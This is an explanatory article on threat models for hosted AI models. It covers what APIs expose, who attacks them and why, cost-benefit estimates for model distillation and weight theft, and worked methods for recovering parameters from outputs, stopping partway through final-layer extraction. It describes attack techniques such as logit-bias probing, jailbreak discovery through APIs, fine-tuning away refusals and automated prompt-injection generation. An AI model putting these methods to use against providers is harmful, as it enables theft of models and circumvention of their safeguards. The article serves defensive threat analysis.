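# Threat models for hosted AI models: what attackers can take or break through an API, and when it pays

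## What a hosted model exposes, and who might attack it

A hosted AI model runs on its owner's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program may call another. The network address that receives the requests and returns the answers is called the endpoint. The owner keeps the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. Companies host models this way partly to charge for each use, and partly because training is expensive but a file of weights is easy to copy. Still, every answer reveals a little about the model. A customer who collects enough answers, or well-chosen ones, may be able to imitate the model, calculate some of its weights, make it repeat private text, or find inputs that defeat its restrictions. Threat modelling means deciding which of these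 attacks an owner should expect, and from whom.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer's program sends an endpoint the words "The sky is" and a few settings. Before the model runs, the provider, or the company that built an app on the provider's model, usually adds a system prompt in front of the customer's text. The system prompt contains instructions, such as what tone to take and which subjects to refuse, and the customer normally does not see it.

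Software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model passes these numbers through its layers, multiplying and adding with its weights, and produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score for how well its token would continue the text. The provider can withhold all of this, including the weights and the logits.

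Many attacks depend on the gradient, a list of numbers that describe how a small change in each input or weight would change the model's output or its error. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and anyone who has the weights can compute the gradients. An endpoint does not need gradients to answer a request, and ordinary commercial endpoints do not return them.

The logits become probabilities through a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

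p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here is the calculation for a toy vocabulary of three tokens.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| grey | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| green | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The last column holds the logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Some endpoints return logprobs with the text. Neighbouring logprobs differ by exactly 1, just as the logits do. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. A customer who sees every logprob therefore knows the logits up to one unknown added constant.

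Some APIs also accept a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to the score of a chosen token. Customers can use it to encourage or forbid particular words, but combining it with logprobs can reveal more than either setting does alone. For example, if an endpoint reports a logprob only for the most likely token, it normally hides the one for "green" when that token has a probability of 0.090. Adding 3 to the score of "green" raises its probability to 0.665 and makes it the most likely token, so the endpoint reports its logprob. The customer can then calculate the original 0.090 from that logprob and the known bias.

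The server still has to pick a token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The server divides the logits by a temperature setting, applies softmax, keeps only the most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and uses those probabilities to draw a token at random. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "blue" rises from 0.665 to 0.867. If the server keeps only one candidate, it returns "blue" every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The server then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

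Before answering, recent models often generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text where they work through the problem. The provider can return the full trace, a summary of it or neither. It can also run the answer through a filter before sending it.

Providers differ in what their APIs expose. In Liu and colleagues' table, GPT-4 and Gemini return probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models returns five, and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return none. Claude's API lets customers adjust the decoding settings, but GPT-5's does not. Since even models from the same vendor can differ, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 do, a threat model should start from the current documentation for the exact endpoint.

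A fine-tuning API, by contrast, lets a customer change the weights of a copy of the model without seeing them. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains the copy further on them, and the customer then sends requests to the altered copy.

### Levels of access

White-box access means having the model's weights, while black-box access means only being able to send ordinary requests and read the answers. Grey-box access is in between, with partial knowledge of the model or outputs beyond the text.

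| What the attacker has | Usual name | Classes of attack it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Black-box | Distillation (training another model on the answers); data extraction (getting the model to reproduce training text or its system prompt); jailbreaks (prompts that get round the model's restrictions), found by trial and error or worked out on a surrogate model the attacker holds |
| Text and a visible reasoning trace | Grey-box | Distillation of the working as well as the answer |
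| Text with logprobs, perhaps with logit bias | Grey-box | Parameter recovery (calculating actual weights); tests of whether a given text was in the training data; searches for harmful prompts that use the scores as a guide |
| A fine-tuning API | Grey-box | Training the model out of its refusals |
| Full weights | White-box | Gradient-based attacks on the model itself; unlimited copying, inspection and modification |

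The rows are not strictly cumulative, since a provider can offer fine-tuning without returning logprobs, or logprobs without fine-tuning. Each choice allows a different attack.

Authors also use the names loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them by what the attacker knows. Its white-box attacker has the training data and training settings as well as the model, and an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights counts as grey-box. Liu and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who receives probabilities for the top tokens. An attack described as black-box may therefore fail on an endpoint that returns only text, so it helps to check which outputs the attack used.

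An attacker may also reach a model through somebody else's product. *ATLAS* (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this route separately from direct API access. The product may hide settings that the API offers. But many products run on the same few models, so an attacker can look for a jailbreak through the API and then use it against the products.

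### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and limits. The goal should be specific enough to tell whether the attacker has reached it. For example, "train a model that scores as well as the hosted one on programming tasks" is specific enough, unlike "steal the model".

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) divide an attacker's knowledge into two kinds. Domain knowledge concerns the task, and they advise assuming that the attacker has as much of it as the model's designer. Deployment knowledge concerns the particular model, such as its architecture, its training data, and whether it began as a model that anyone can download. A provider can keep deployment knowledge secret, at least for a while.

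Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker capabilities that matter for generative models: controlling some of the training data, controlling documents the model reads while it works, modifying the model's parameters, and sending it queries. A customer of a hosted model can always send queries, and a fine-tuning API also gives the customer some control over the parameters. Control of outside documents matters when the endpoint fetches web pages or files.

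The attacker's limits are the part of a threat model that people most often leave out. They include money, time, the risk of a lawsuit and above all the query budget, which is the number of requests an attacker can pay for or can send before the provider stops it. Liu and colleagues define safety by the number of requests an attack takes. An endpoint meets their standard for passages of *l* tokens if any black-box attacker needs at least 2^*b* requests, on average, to make it emit a protected passage of that length. With *b* = 20, that is about a million requests. Whether that is a lot depends on the attacker, so the definition is useful only alongside an estimate of how many requests the attacker can send.

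A complete threat model might describe a rival firm that wants a programming assistant as good as the target. The firm knows the public documentation and already has a capable open model to train. It can buy ordinary accounts that return text without logprobs. It will give up if the attack costs more than paying programmers to write the training examples. If the attacker were instead a novelist who wanted to find out whether their book was in the training data, the relevant knowledge, resources, access and spending limit would all be different.

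### Who attacks, and what they want

Jagielski and colleagues separate attackers who want the model itself from those who want a copy to study, so that they can attack the original more effectively. They call these motives theft and reconnaissance. The division is sound, but it covers only model extraction, and many people who misuse an endpoint have no interest in owning the model.

Rival developers would copy a model to get a comparable product for less than it would cost to build one. They want the copy to perform well on the tasks that customers pay for, and the model's text answers may be all they need to make it. MITRE also describes a customer who copies a model to stop paying for each request.

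Criminals want something they can use or sell, such as answers that the provider's rules forbid, free use of another person's account, or personal details from other customers' prompts. Weights would be worth little to most of them without the hardware to run a large model. A criminal who only wants to hurt the owner can run up the owner's computing bill without taking anything, by sending floods of requests or requests that are very expensive to answer. MITRE lists this as cost harvesting.

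A state may want what a rival developer wants, for its own companies or armed forces, and it may also want to know what particular people have typed into the model. It differs from the other attackers mainly because its intelligence services can also try to break into the servers or recruit an employee. It will probably attack through the API only when that is cheaper, harder to detect or enough to get what it wants.

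Litigants and journalists want evidence. A publisher in a copyright case needs the model to reproduce a recognisable passage from its book, and one clear example that others can repeat is more useful than many near misses. The provider's monitoring software may be unable to distinguish the publisher's attempts from attempts to steal personal data. Liu and colleagues treat copyrighted paragraphs and personal details as the same kind of target, though the paragraphs are longer.

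Researchers want a result they can publish, and a partial one is often enough. They can publish the recovery of a single layer of a network, though a thief could hardly sell it. Their published work can also help other attackers. MITRE lists searching published vulnerability research as an attack technique, since an attacker may find working code there as well as the idea. An attack that took specialists a year to devise can then take the next person an afternoon, so a threat model based on unskilled attackers has to be revisited whenever a relevant paper appears.

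### Three aims of model extraction

"Copying a model" can mean several things, some much harder than others. Jagielski and colleagues worked with classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A language model is also a classifier each time it predicts a token, with the text so far as the input and the vocabulary as the classes. Here, O is the target model and Ô is the attacker's copy.

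An attacker who wants task accuracy tries to maximise the probability that the copy's answer, Ô(x), equals the correct answer, y. This attacker gains nothing by copying the target's mistakes. In one experiment, the target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker sent it about 130,000 images from a public collection and trained copies on its answers. The best copy reached 64.5% accuracy, against 62.5% for a model trained the same way on the collection's own labels. The target scored 84.2%, so the copy fell well short of it, but the attacker still gained something from the Instagram photographs without seeing them.

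Fidelity means agreement with the target, including its errors. The attacker maximises the probability that the copy's output Ô(x) matches the target's output O(x) over a chosen range of inputs. For example, a fraudster who wants to slip payments past a bank's detection model needs a copy that wrongly approves the same payments. A copy that catches fraud better than the bank's model would mislead him. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity, which is agreement with the target's labels, from accuracy, which is agreement with the dataset's labels.

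Functional equivalence is the extreme case, where Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input, including meaningless ones that no customer would send. An attacker might want it in order to examine how the model works internally, for instance to see whether a model built for one purpose has also learned to detect a private attribute of the people in its data.

Even a functionally equivalent copy need not have the original weights. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 2, replace any negative result with zero, and then multiply by 3. If the two multipliers were 4 and 1.5 instead, the output would be the same for every input. Neurons can also swap places without changing the network's output. An attacker who sees only requests and answers cannot tell such networks apart, so the most they can recover is one of the networks that behave identically.

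Ordinary training does not produce a copy that is close to equivalent to the target. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on small images of clothing, giving the attacker the target's exact training set and method. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. When the researchers also matched the random choices made during training, agreement rose only to 93.7%, because tiny variations in the graphics chips' arithmetic still made the models diverge. On random noise, agreement was between 59% and 66%. These copies are good enough for a rival developer, but someone who needs exact equivalence has to calculate the weights directly. The same researchers did this for networks with one hidden layer, given very precise logits.

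Two theoretical results bear on how far such calculation can go in general, but both concern worst cases and neither protects an ordinary trained model. Jagielski's group showed that, given the weights of two networks, checking whether they are equivalent is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient general method is thought to exist. Vassilev and colleagues misreport this as a proof that functionally equivalent extraction is itself NP-hard. A separate theorem shows that some specially built networks take a very large number of requests to extract, on the order of 10^24 for one with 8-bit inputs and 30 hidden neurons.

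### What the attack taxonomies offer

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by type of AI system, stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They give each class an identifier, so that two organisations can be sure they mean the same one. For generative models, the attacker's goals are disrupting the service, corrupting its output, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. A model's owner can start from this list and rule out any attack that needs a capability the endpoint does not grant. Model theft is easy to miss because it is classed under privacy, and the index lists model extraction only for predictive systems, though the text applies it to generative ones as well.

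ATLAS classifies attacks by what the attacker does. Its July 2026 data has 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration, each with techniques under it. Each technique is graded Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, depending on the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define Feasible as shown to work in research. MITRE grades "Extract AI Model" as Realized. It grades two attacks on training data as only Feasible, namely inferring whether a record was in the data and reconstructing the data from confidence scores. The grades help in deciding what to look at first, but only if one reads the entry as well as its title. "Extract AI Model" describes training a new model on the target's answers, so its grade isn't evidence that anyone outside a laboratory has calculated a hosted model's weights.

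The ATLAS catalogue also changes quickly, so a threat model that cites it should give the version. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and that ATLAS has switched to monthly releases.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) objects that lists sorted by type of attack do not show a designer which component is exposed, and therefore where to put a defence. For a hosted model, following a request through the system, as above, provides much of this information.

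Neither taxonomy estimates what an attack costs or what it would be worth to the attacker, so the model's owner has to find that out elsewhere. MITRE notes that attacks through an API generally take more queries than attacks with full access, but an ATLAS entry has no field for cost, and a technique marked Realized might cost a hundred dollars or ten million. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on how the model is used.

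## Estimating what an attack costs and what it earns

An attacker who wants something from a hosted model can often get it, or something close to it, in another way. An attack on the endpoint therefore has to pay better than the best of those other ways. It is attractive when

p × V − C − F > A

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the attacker. C is the cost of the attack, which the attacker incurs even if it fails. F is the expected penalty, the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm it would do. A is the gain from the best alternative, after its own costs and risks. If the only alternative is to give up, A is zero.

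The rule does not include the owner's loss. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. For example, a firm that would never have bought access may gain a lot by copying a model for internal use, while the owner loses very little.

F varies widely between attackers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for American sanctions, puts the expected cost to Chinese copiers at "near-zero". They face no meaningful legal or commercial consequences, and US prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China. A company with offices and customers in the United States has much more to lose, because the model's owner could sue it there.

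### What goes into the cost

Tokens are the easiest part of an attack's cost to estimate. Suppose an attacker wants a million exchanges, each with 1,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, from an endpoint that charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The billion input tokens cost $4,000 and the three billion output tokens cost $60,000, for a total of $64,000, or 6.4 cents per exchange.

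Few attackers would pay exactly that. The table shows how the bill changes under some assumed discounts and rates of waste.

| How the attacker buys | Every answer is usable | The attacker keeps 40% and needs a million |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $64,000 | $160,000 |
| Half price, for requests that can wait | $32,000 | $80,000 |
| Stolen access at a tenth of list price | $6,400 | $16,000 |

An attacker who discards 60% of the answers has to buy 2.5 million exchanges to keep a million, which more than cancels the savings from a half-price rate. A discount on repeated input, such as the same instructions at the top of every prompt, could save at most $4,000 of the original $64,000. The estimate for stolen access, which looks very cheap here, has to include the cost of replacing accounts that the provider shuts down.

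Setting up accounts also costs money. Just Security reports that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, or about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, a million exchanges would take 1,500 accounts. If each account cost $4 to create, the attacker would pay $6,000.

The attacker also needs good prompts. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) separate the query budget from what they call the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Resending an old prompt costs only the tokens, but somebody has to write or find a new one, and they note that producing carefully designed prompts at scale is costly. Their framework treats filtering the answers and training the student model as free. That is reasonable for comparing defences,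 since the provider cannot control what happens on the attacker's own computers, but it understates the total cost of the attack.

Labour is often the largest cost of an attack, and query counts don't measure it. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. At a cent a query, the winners would have spent $2.88 less than the third-placed entrant. But the winners were a team of two who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, since they were partly waiting to see how others did, but their extra labour was still worth far more than any saving on queries.

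Sending fewer requests does not always reduce the fees an attacker pays the provider. *SNAPRAG* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up private documents before answering. The attack reduces the number of exchanges with the target, but in a test on Wikipedia text it cost $11.56 in fees to the target's provider, compared with $10.98 for a competing method. The attacker saves money elsewhere by not needing a second language model to write the queries.

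Finally, an attacker pays for failed attempts too. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, the average cost of a success is c/q. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests a way of altering images so that hosted models misread them. With 61 requests per image, it worked on 90% of images against GPT-5 and 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scaling the fees reported for 121 requests down to 61 gives about 9 cents per success against GPT-5 and 18 cents against Claude. An older attack worked only 2% of the time against GPT-5, with 241 requests per image. At the same price per request, each success would cost about $15.

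This example uses invented figures to apply the whole rule to the rival firm that wants a programming assistant. The firm buys the million exchanges at list price, including those it will discard. It pays two engineers $20,000 a month each for three months and spends $20,000 on computing to train the copy.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value if it works: four months of sales at $150,000 profit a month | $600,000 |
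| Multiplied by a 50% chance of success | $300,000 |
| Tokens | −$64,000 |
| Accounts | −$6,000 |
| Labour | −$120,000 |
| Computing | −$20,000 |
| Expected penalty: 5% chance of losing $400,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net gain from attacking | $70,000 |

The attack is profitable, but if the firm could make $100,000 by improving a free model with programming examples that its own staff write, it should do that instead. Halving the token price would raise the gain from attacking to $102,000, slightly more than the alternative. When the gains are this close, the owner should treat the more profitable option as unknown.

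### The attacker's alternatives

The cheapest alternative is usually an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. It is free, has no provider who might ban the user, and gives white-box access from the start. An attacker who wants harmful text or a cheap assistant therefore has reason to pay only for what the hosted model offers beyond the best open one.

That difference shrinks with time. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag is roughly how long a free substitute takes to appear. The estimate of four months of sales for the rival firm is based on this figure. If the firm starts on the day the target is released and takes three months to make its copy, it has four months left before customers can get something as good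 for free. A one-month delay would cut the expected value by $75,000, which is more than the whole token bill, and turn the $70,000 gain into a $5,000 loss.

The lag may depend on copying. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with much less computing power. If so, the lag would be longer without distillation, and each copy would keep its value longer. An individual attacker can still wait for somebody else to copy the model and release the copy.

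An attacker could instead train a model from scratch. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that this is often easier than theft, and that a stolen model is at best as good as the original, so the thief is always behind the owner. One published attack copied a commercial translation service for a single pair of languages. The service handles more than 100 languages, so copying all of it would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times and collecting real sentences in every language. They say an attacker willing to do that much work might as well build a translator.

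Their argument works less well for a large language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Caliber* that training Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took 30.84 million hours of graphics-chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, nearly a thousand times the token bill in the example. A copier also doesn't have to reproduce everything the target can do. It can download an open model and use the target's answers to improve it at one task. The relevant comparison is then with improving the same open model using examples from elsewhere, which is much cheaper than training from scratch.

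Those examples may be conversations with the target that someone else recorded. A reseller, which sells access to a provider's models, can keep its customers' prompts and the answers. Someone who buys these records needs no accounts on the target and sends it no requests that the provider could notice. However, the buyer doesn't choose the prompts and may be unable to check that the answers came from the model the seller names.

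### Breaking in to take the weights

An attacker can also steal the file of weights directly instead of going through the endpoint. An intruder might use an administrator's password, exploit a software flaw, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND lists these routes and the defences against them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes. The RAND report estimates how feasible each route would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and then defines five levels of security.

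Unlike copying a model through its API, a break-in requires spending most of the money on getting in, and the attacker may end up with nothing. But a successful attacker gets full white-box access, with no query budget and no loss of quality. The file may be large (a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte), and running the model requires expensive hardware. The penalties are also heavier, since breaking into a company's computers is plainly a crime, while the legality of copying answers is less certain. Break-ins therefore suit states better than small firms or most criminals.

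In a later report, RAND extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train a model well. It identifies 44 ways to obtain them and considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and places. Stealing them would make it cheaper for an attacker to train its own model, so an owner who guards only the weights may leave a cheaper attack open.

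### Do real attackers use gradients?

If attackers compare costs like this, they should avoid difficult techniques whenever an easy one will do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about attacks that use gradients to find tiny, misleading changes to an image. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could design a subtle pattern to stick on it, but that takes expertise and may not fool the model in the car. It would be easier to knock the sign over. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with the lower quality. The researchers looked for a real product where an attacker would need a change that no human could notice, and found no compelling example. These cases show that easier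 methods exist, but not how often attackers choose them.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for that evidence in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a logo, restyling the company's name or omitting it, and phishers had used some of them for decades. A search of more than 1,600 reports in a public database of AI failures found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

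This is decent evidence that low-effort methods are common, but weaker evidence that gradient-based ones are absent. The researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have reached the analysts, and a good gradient-based attack would aim to produce such a page. Also, no one can reliably tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in slides for a 2023 talk, in answer to their own question about real attackers.

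Later papers repeat the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but its source is Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) is more useful because it points out that an attacker without gradients can still search systematically, by changing a file at random, keeping whichever version fools the detector best, and repeating.

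The finding about gradients comes from systems that detect phishing and other abuse, so it is less useful for hosted language models than the economic reasoning. That reasoning suggests that most attackers will collect text answers, reuse known jailbreaks or buy accounts before they try to calculate a model's weights.

### When labour gets cheaper, or money isn't the aim

One reply is that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the skilled work. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports a system called PIMiner that develops prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a target model will read. The exploration used an estimated $115 in tokens from a Claude model, and queries to the target models cost about $20. With a Claude subscription, the only out-of-pocket cost was the $20 for queries. These figures omit the time researchers spent building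 PIMiner, but a later user with the code would not have to repeat that work.

Cheaper labour changes only some decisions about attacks. Suppose a simple attack takes $2,000 of labour and $1,000 in fees, and a sophisticated one takes $50,000 of labour and $500 in fees. If agents cut labour costs by 90%, the difference in total cost falls from $47,500 to $4,300. An attacker who values the better result at an extra $10,000 would now choose the sophisticated attack. So evidence from 2022 that attackers avoid laborious methods is a poor guide to whether they will avoid methods that an agent can carry out. But agents also make the alternatives to attacking cheaper. If they halved the rival firm's labour bill, its gain from attacking would rise to $130,000, but if the other plan also involved $120,000 of labour, the gain from that would rise to $160,000, so the firm still wouldn't attack.

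The rule also applies to attackers who are not trying to make money, but V then stands for whatever they care about, which is harder for an owner to estimate. A researcher may choose a difficult attack because nobody has published it before, even when an easier one would reach the same result. Sales figures may not include all of the value to a state. Just Security, for example, cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

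Some attackers have no good alternative to attacking the hosted model. A free model is useless to an intelligence service that wants one person's prompts, or to a publisher gathering evidence against the hosted model's owner. For them, A may be close to zero, so they may go ahead with attacks that a rival developer would reject.

### Where estimates go wrong

Published costs tend to be too low because they cover only part of the work. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The price of a successful run normally excludes the failed designs that came before it, so it understates the cost to whoever devises the attack. *SNAPRAG*'s timings exclude setting up the server and the document index. Comparisons between attacks can also mislead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on gradient-based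 attacks each claimed to beat earlier attacks, but used different settings and different numbers of calls to the target, which made the results too optimistic.

Company figures also need care because the companies have a stake in them. A provider that wants legal protection or government action benefits from reporting a large count of fraudulent accounts and exchanges, which outsiders usually can't check. Even an accurate count does not show how many answers the copier kept, how much they helped, or how much the provider lost. Just Security acknowledges that the improvement from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. A copier benefits from reporting a small development budget, which makes its engineers look good. DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million for its R1 model should not be read as the full cost of developing it.

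These figures all leave out campaigns that nobody detected. Wang and colleagues explain that heavy legitimate use can look like extraction, so providers set their detectors to avoid blocking real customers, and some malicious use gets through. The campaigns that providers catch are probably larger and clumsier than the rest. An owner who treats them as typical will overestimate how much an attacker has to spend and underestimate how many attackers there are.

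## Recovering a model's parameters through its API

A model's answers depend on its weights, so each answer gives an attacker an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. With enough equations, the attacker may be able to solve for the weights. For the simplest models, this takes a few dozen requests and costs pennies. For large language models, researchers have recovered only the final layer, and only because some providers offered two particular API settings together.

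### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression is a common way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

Anyone who receives p can calculate the total, because it equals ln(p / (1 − p)). Three requests are then enough to recover the parameters of a model with two weights.

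| x₁ | x₂ | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | −4 | w₂ = −3 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can stop paying for it. Rounding the probabilities makes the copy a little less accurate. If the API rounded them to two decimal places, the last answer would be 0.02, and the attacker would calculate w₂ as −2.90.

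A model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 requests to recover. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on a range of small data sets and needed 41 requests on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices, each theft would have cost less than ten cents. They also attacked Amazon's live service, using models they had trained in their own accounts in place of a victim's, and copied one with 1,485 requests in 149 seconds. The number of requests doesn't depend on how much data went into training, so a customer could have the service train a model on an enormous data set and then copy the model for the price of a few predictions.

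The same team extended the method to a neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown weights and constants. Its equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker searches for values that fit the service's answers, much as in ordinary training. The copy agreed with the target on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 requests and on 99.96% after 11,125. Attacks on this kind of model took up to 100 times as many requests when the service returned labels without probabilities.

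### Finding where a network's units switch on

Later work recovers small neural networks from the shape of their output. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero, a rule called ReLU. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at bends, and each bend occurs where a unit switches on.

Suppose a network with one input and one unit outputs 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who sees exact outputs can find this bend by measuring the slope between pairs of nearby inputs. The change in slope gives the product of the two weights, 2 × 3 = 6, and the attacker doesn't need them separately. With several inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each, and these changes are proportional to the unit's weights. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they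 can calculate the second layer's inputs and repeat the process there.

The change in slope doesn't show on which side of the bend the unit is active. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) and 3 × max(0, 4 − 2x), which have opposite signs inside the parentheses, bend at the same place by the same amount. Trying both signs for every unit in a layer of 20 would mean testing about a million combinations, so much of the research is on faster ways to find the signs.

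Labels alone can be enough to recover a model's parameters. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they meet at the decision boundary, where the label flips. In a ReLU network, this boundary also consists of flat pieces, and it bends wherever a unit switches on. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) finds a unit's sign by starting at such a bend and measuring how far the input can move in each direction before the label changes. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the unit is active, because the output changes faster there. Any one measurement may be misleading, so the attacker takes many and uses the majority result.

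Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack that in theory produces a functionally equivalent copy from labels. It took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. Recovering that many parameters at full precision would take at least about a million requests, because at 32 bits each they hold 3.2 million bits, and a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits.

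Most progress since then has been in reducing computing time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to find every sign without trying all combinations, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) works on the same step. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the network's layout. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude, but its tests are on fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s.

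*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods have not scaled to large language models. An attacker has no practical way to measure slopes, because words, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Large models use smoother functions than ReLU and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle. Their APIs return numbers of limited precision. The models are also much bigger, which is the only one of these problems that faster sign recovery helps with. Llama 3 405B has four million times as many parameters as the network that Chen and colleagues extracted.

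### The final layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the model. Just before a language model produces its logits, it has reduced the whole text to a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

The number *h* is the model's hidden dimension, or width. It is much smaller than the vocabulary size. A typical model might have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

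A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions shows why this matters. The attacker can see only the last three columns of the table.

| Token | Row of W | Logits for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, (2, 1) | Prompt 3, (4, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| E | (1, −2) | −3 | 0 | 6 |

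The third column of logits equals −2 times the first plus 3 times the second. The attacker can work out the −2 and the 3 from tokens A and B alone, and then correctly predict 3, 9 and 6 for the other tokens. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because the model computes each column from only two hidden numbers. The rank of the matrix of logits is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. It equals the hidden dimension if the prompts are varied enough and W has no redundant columns.

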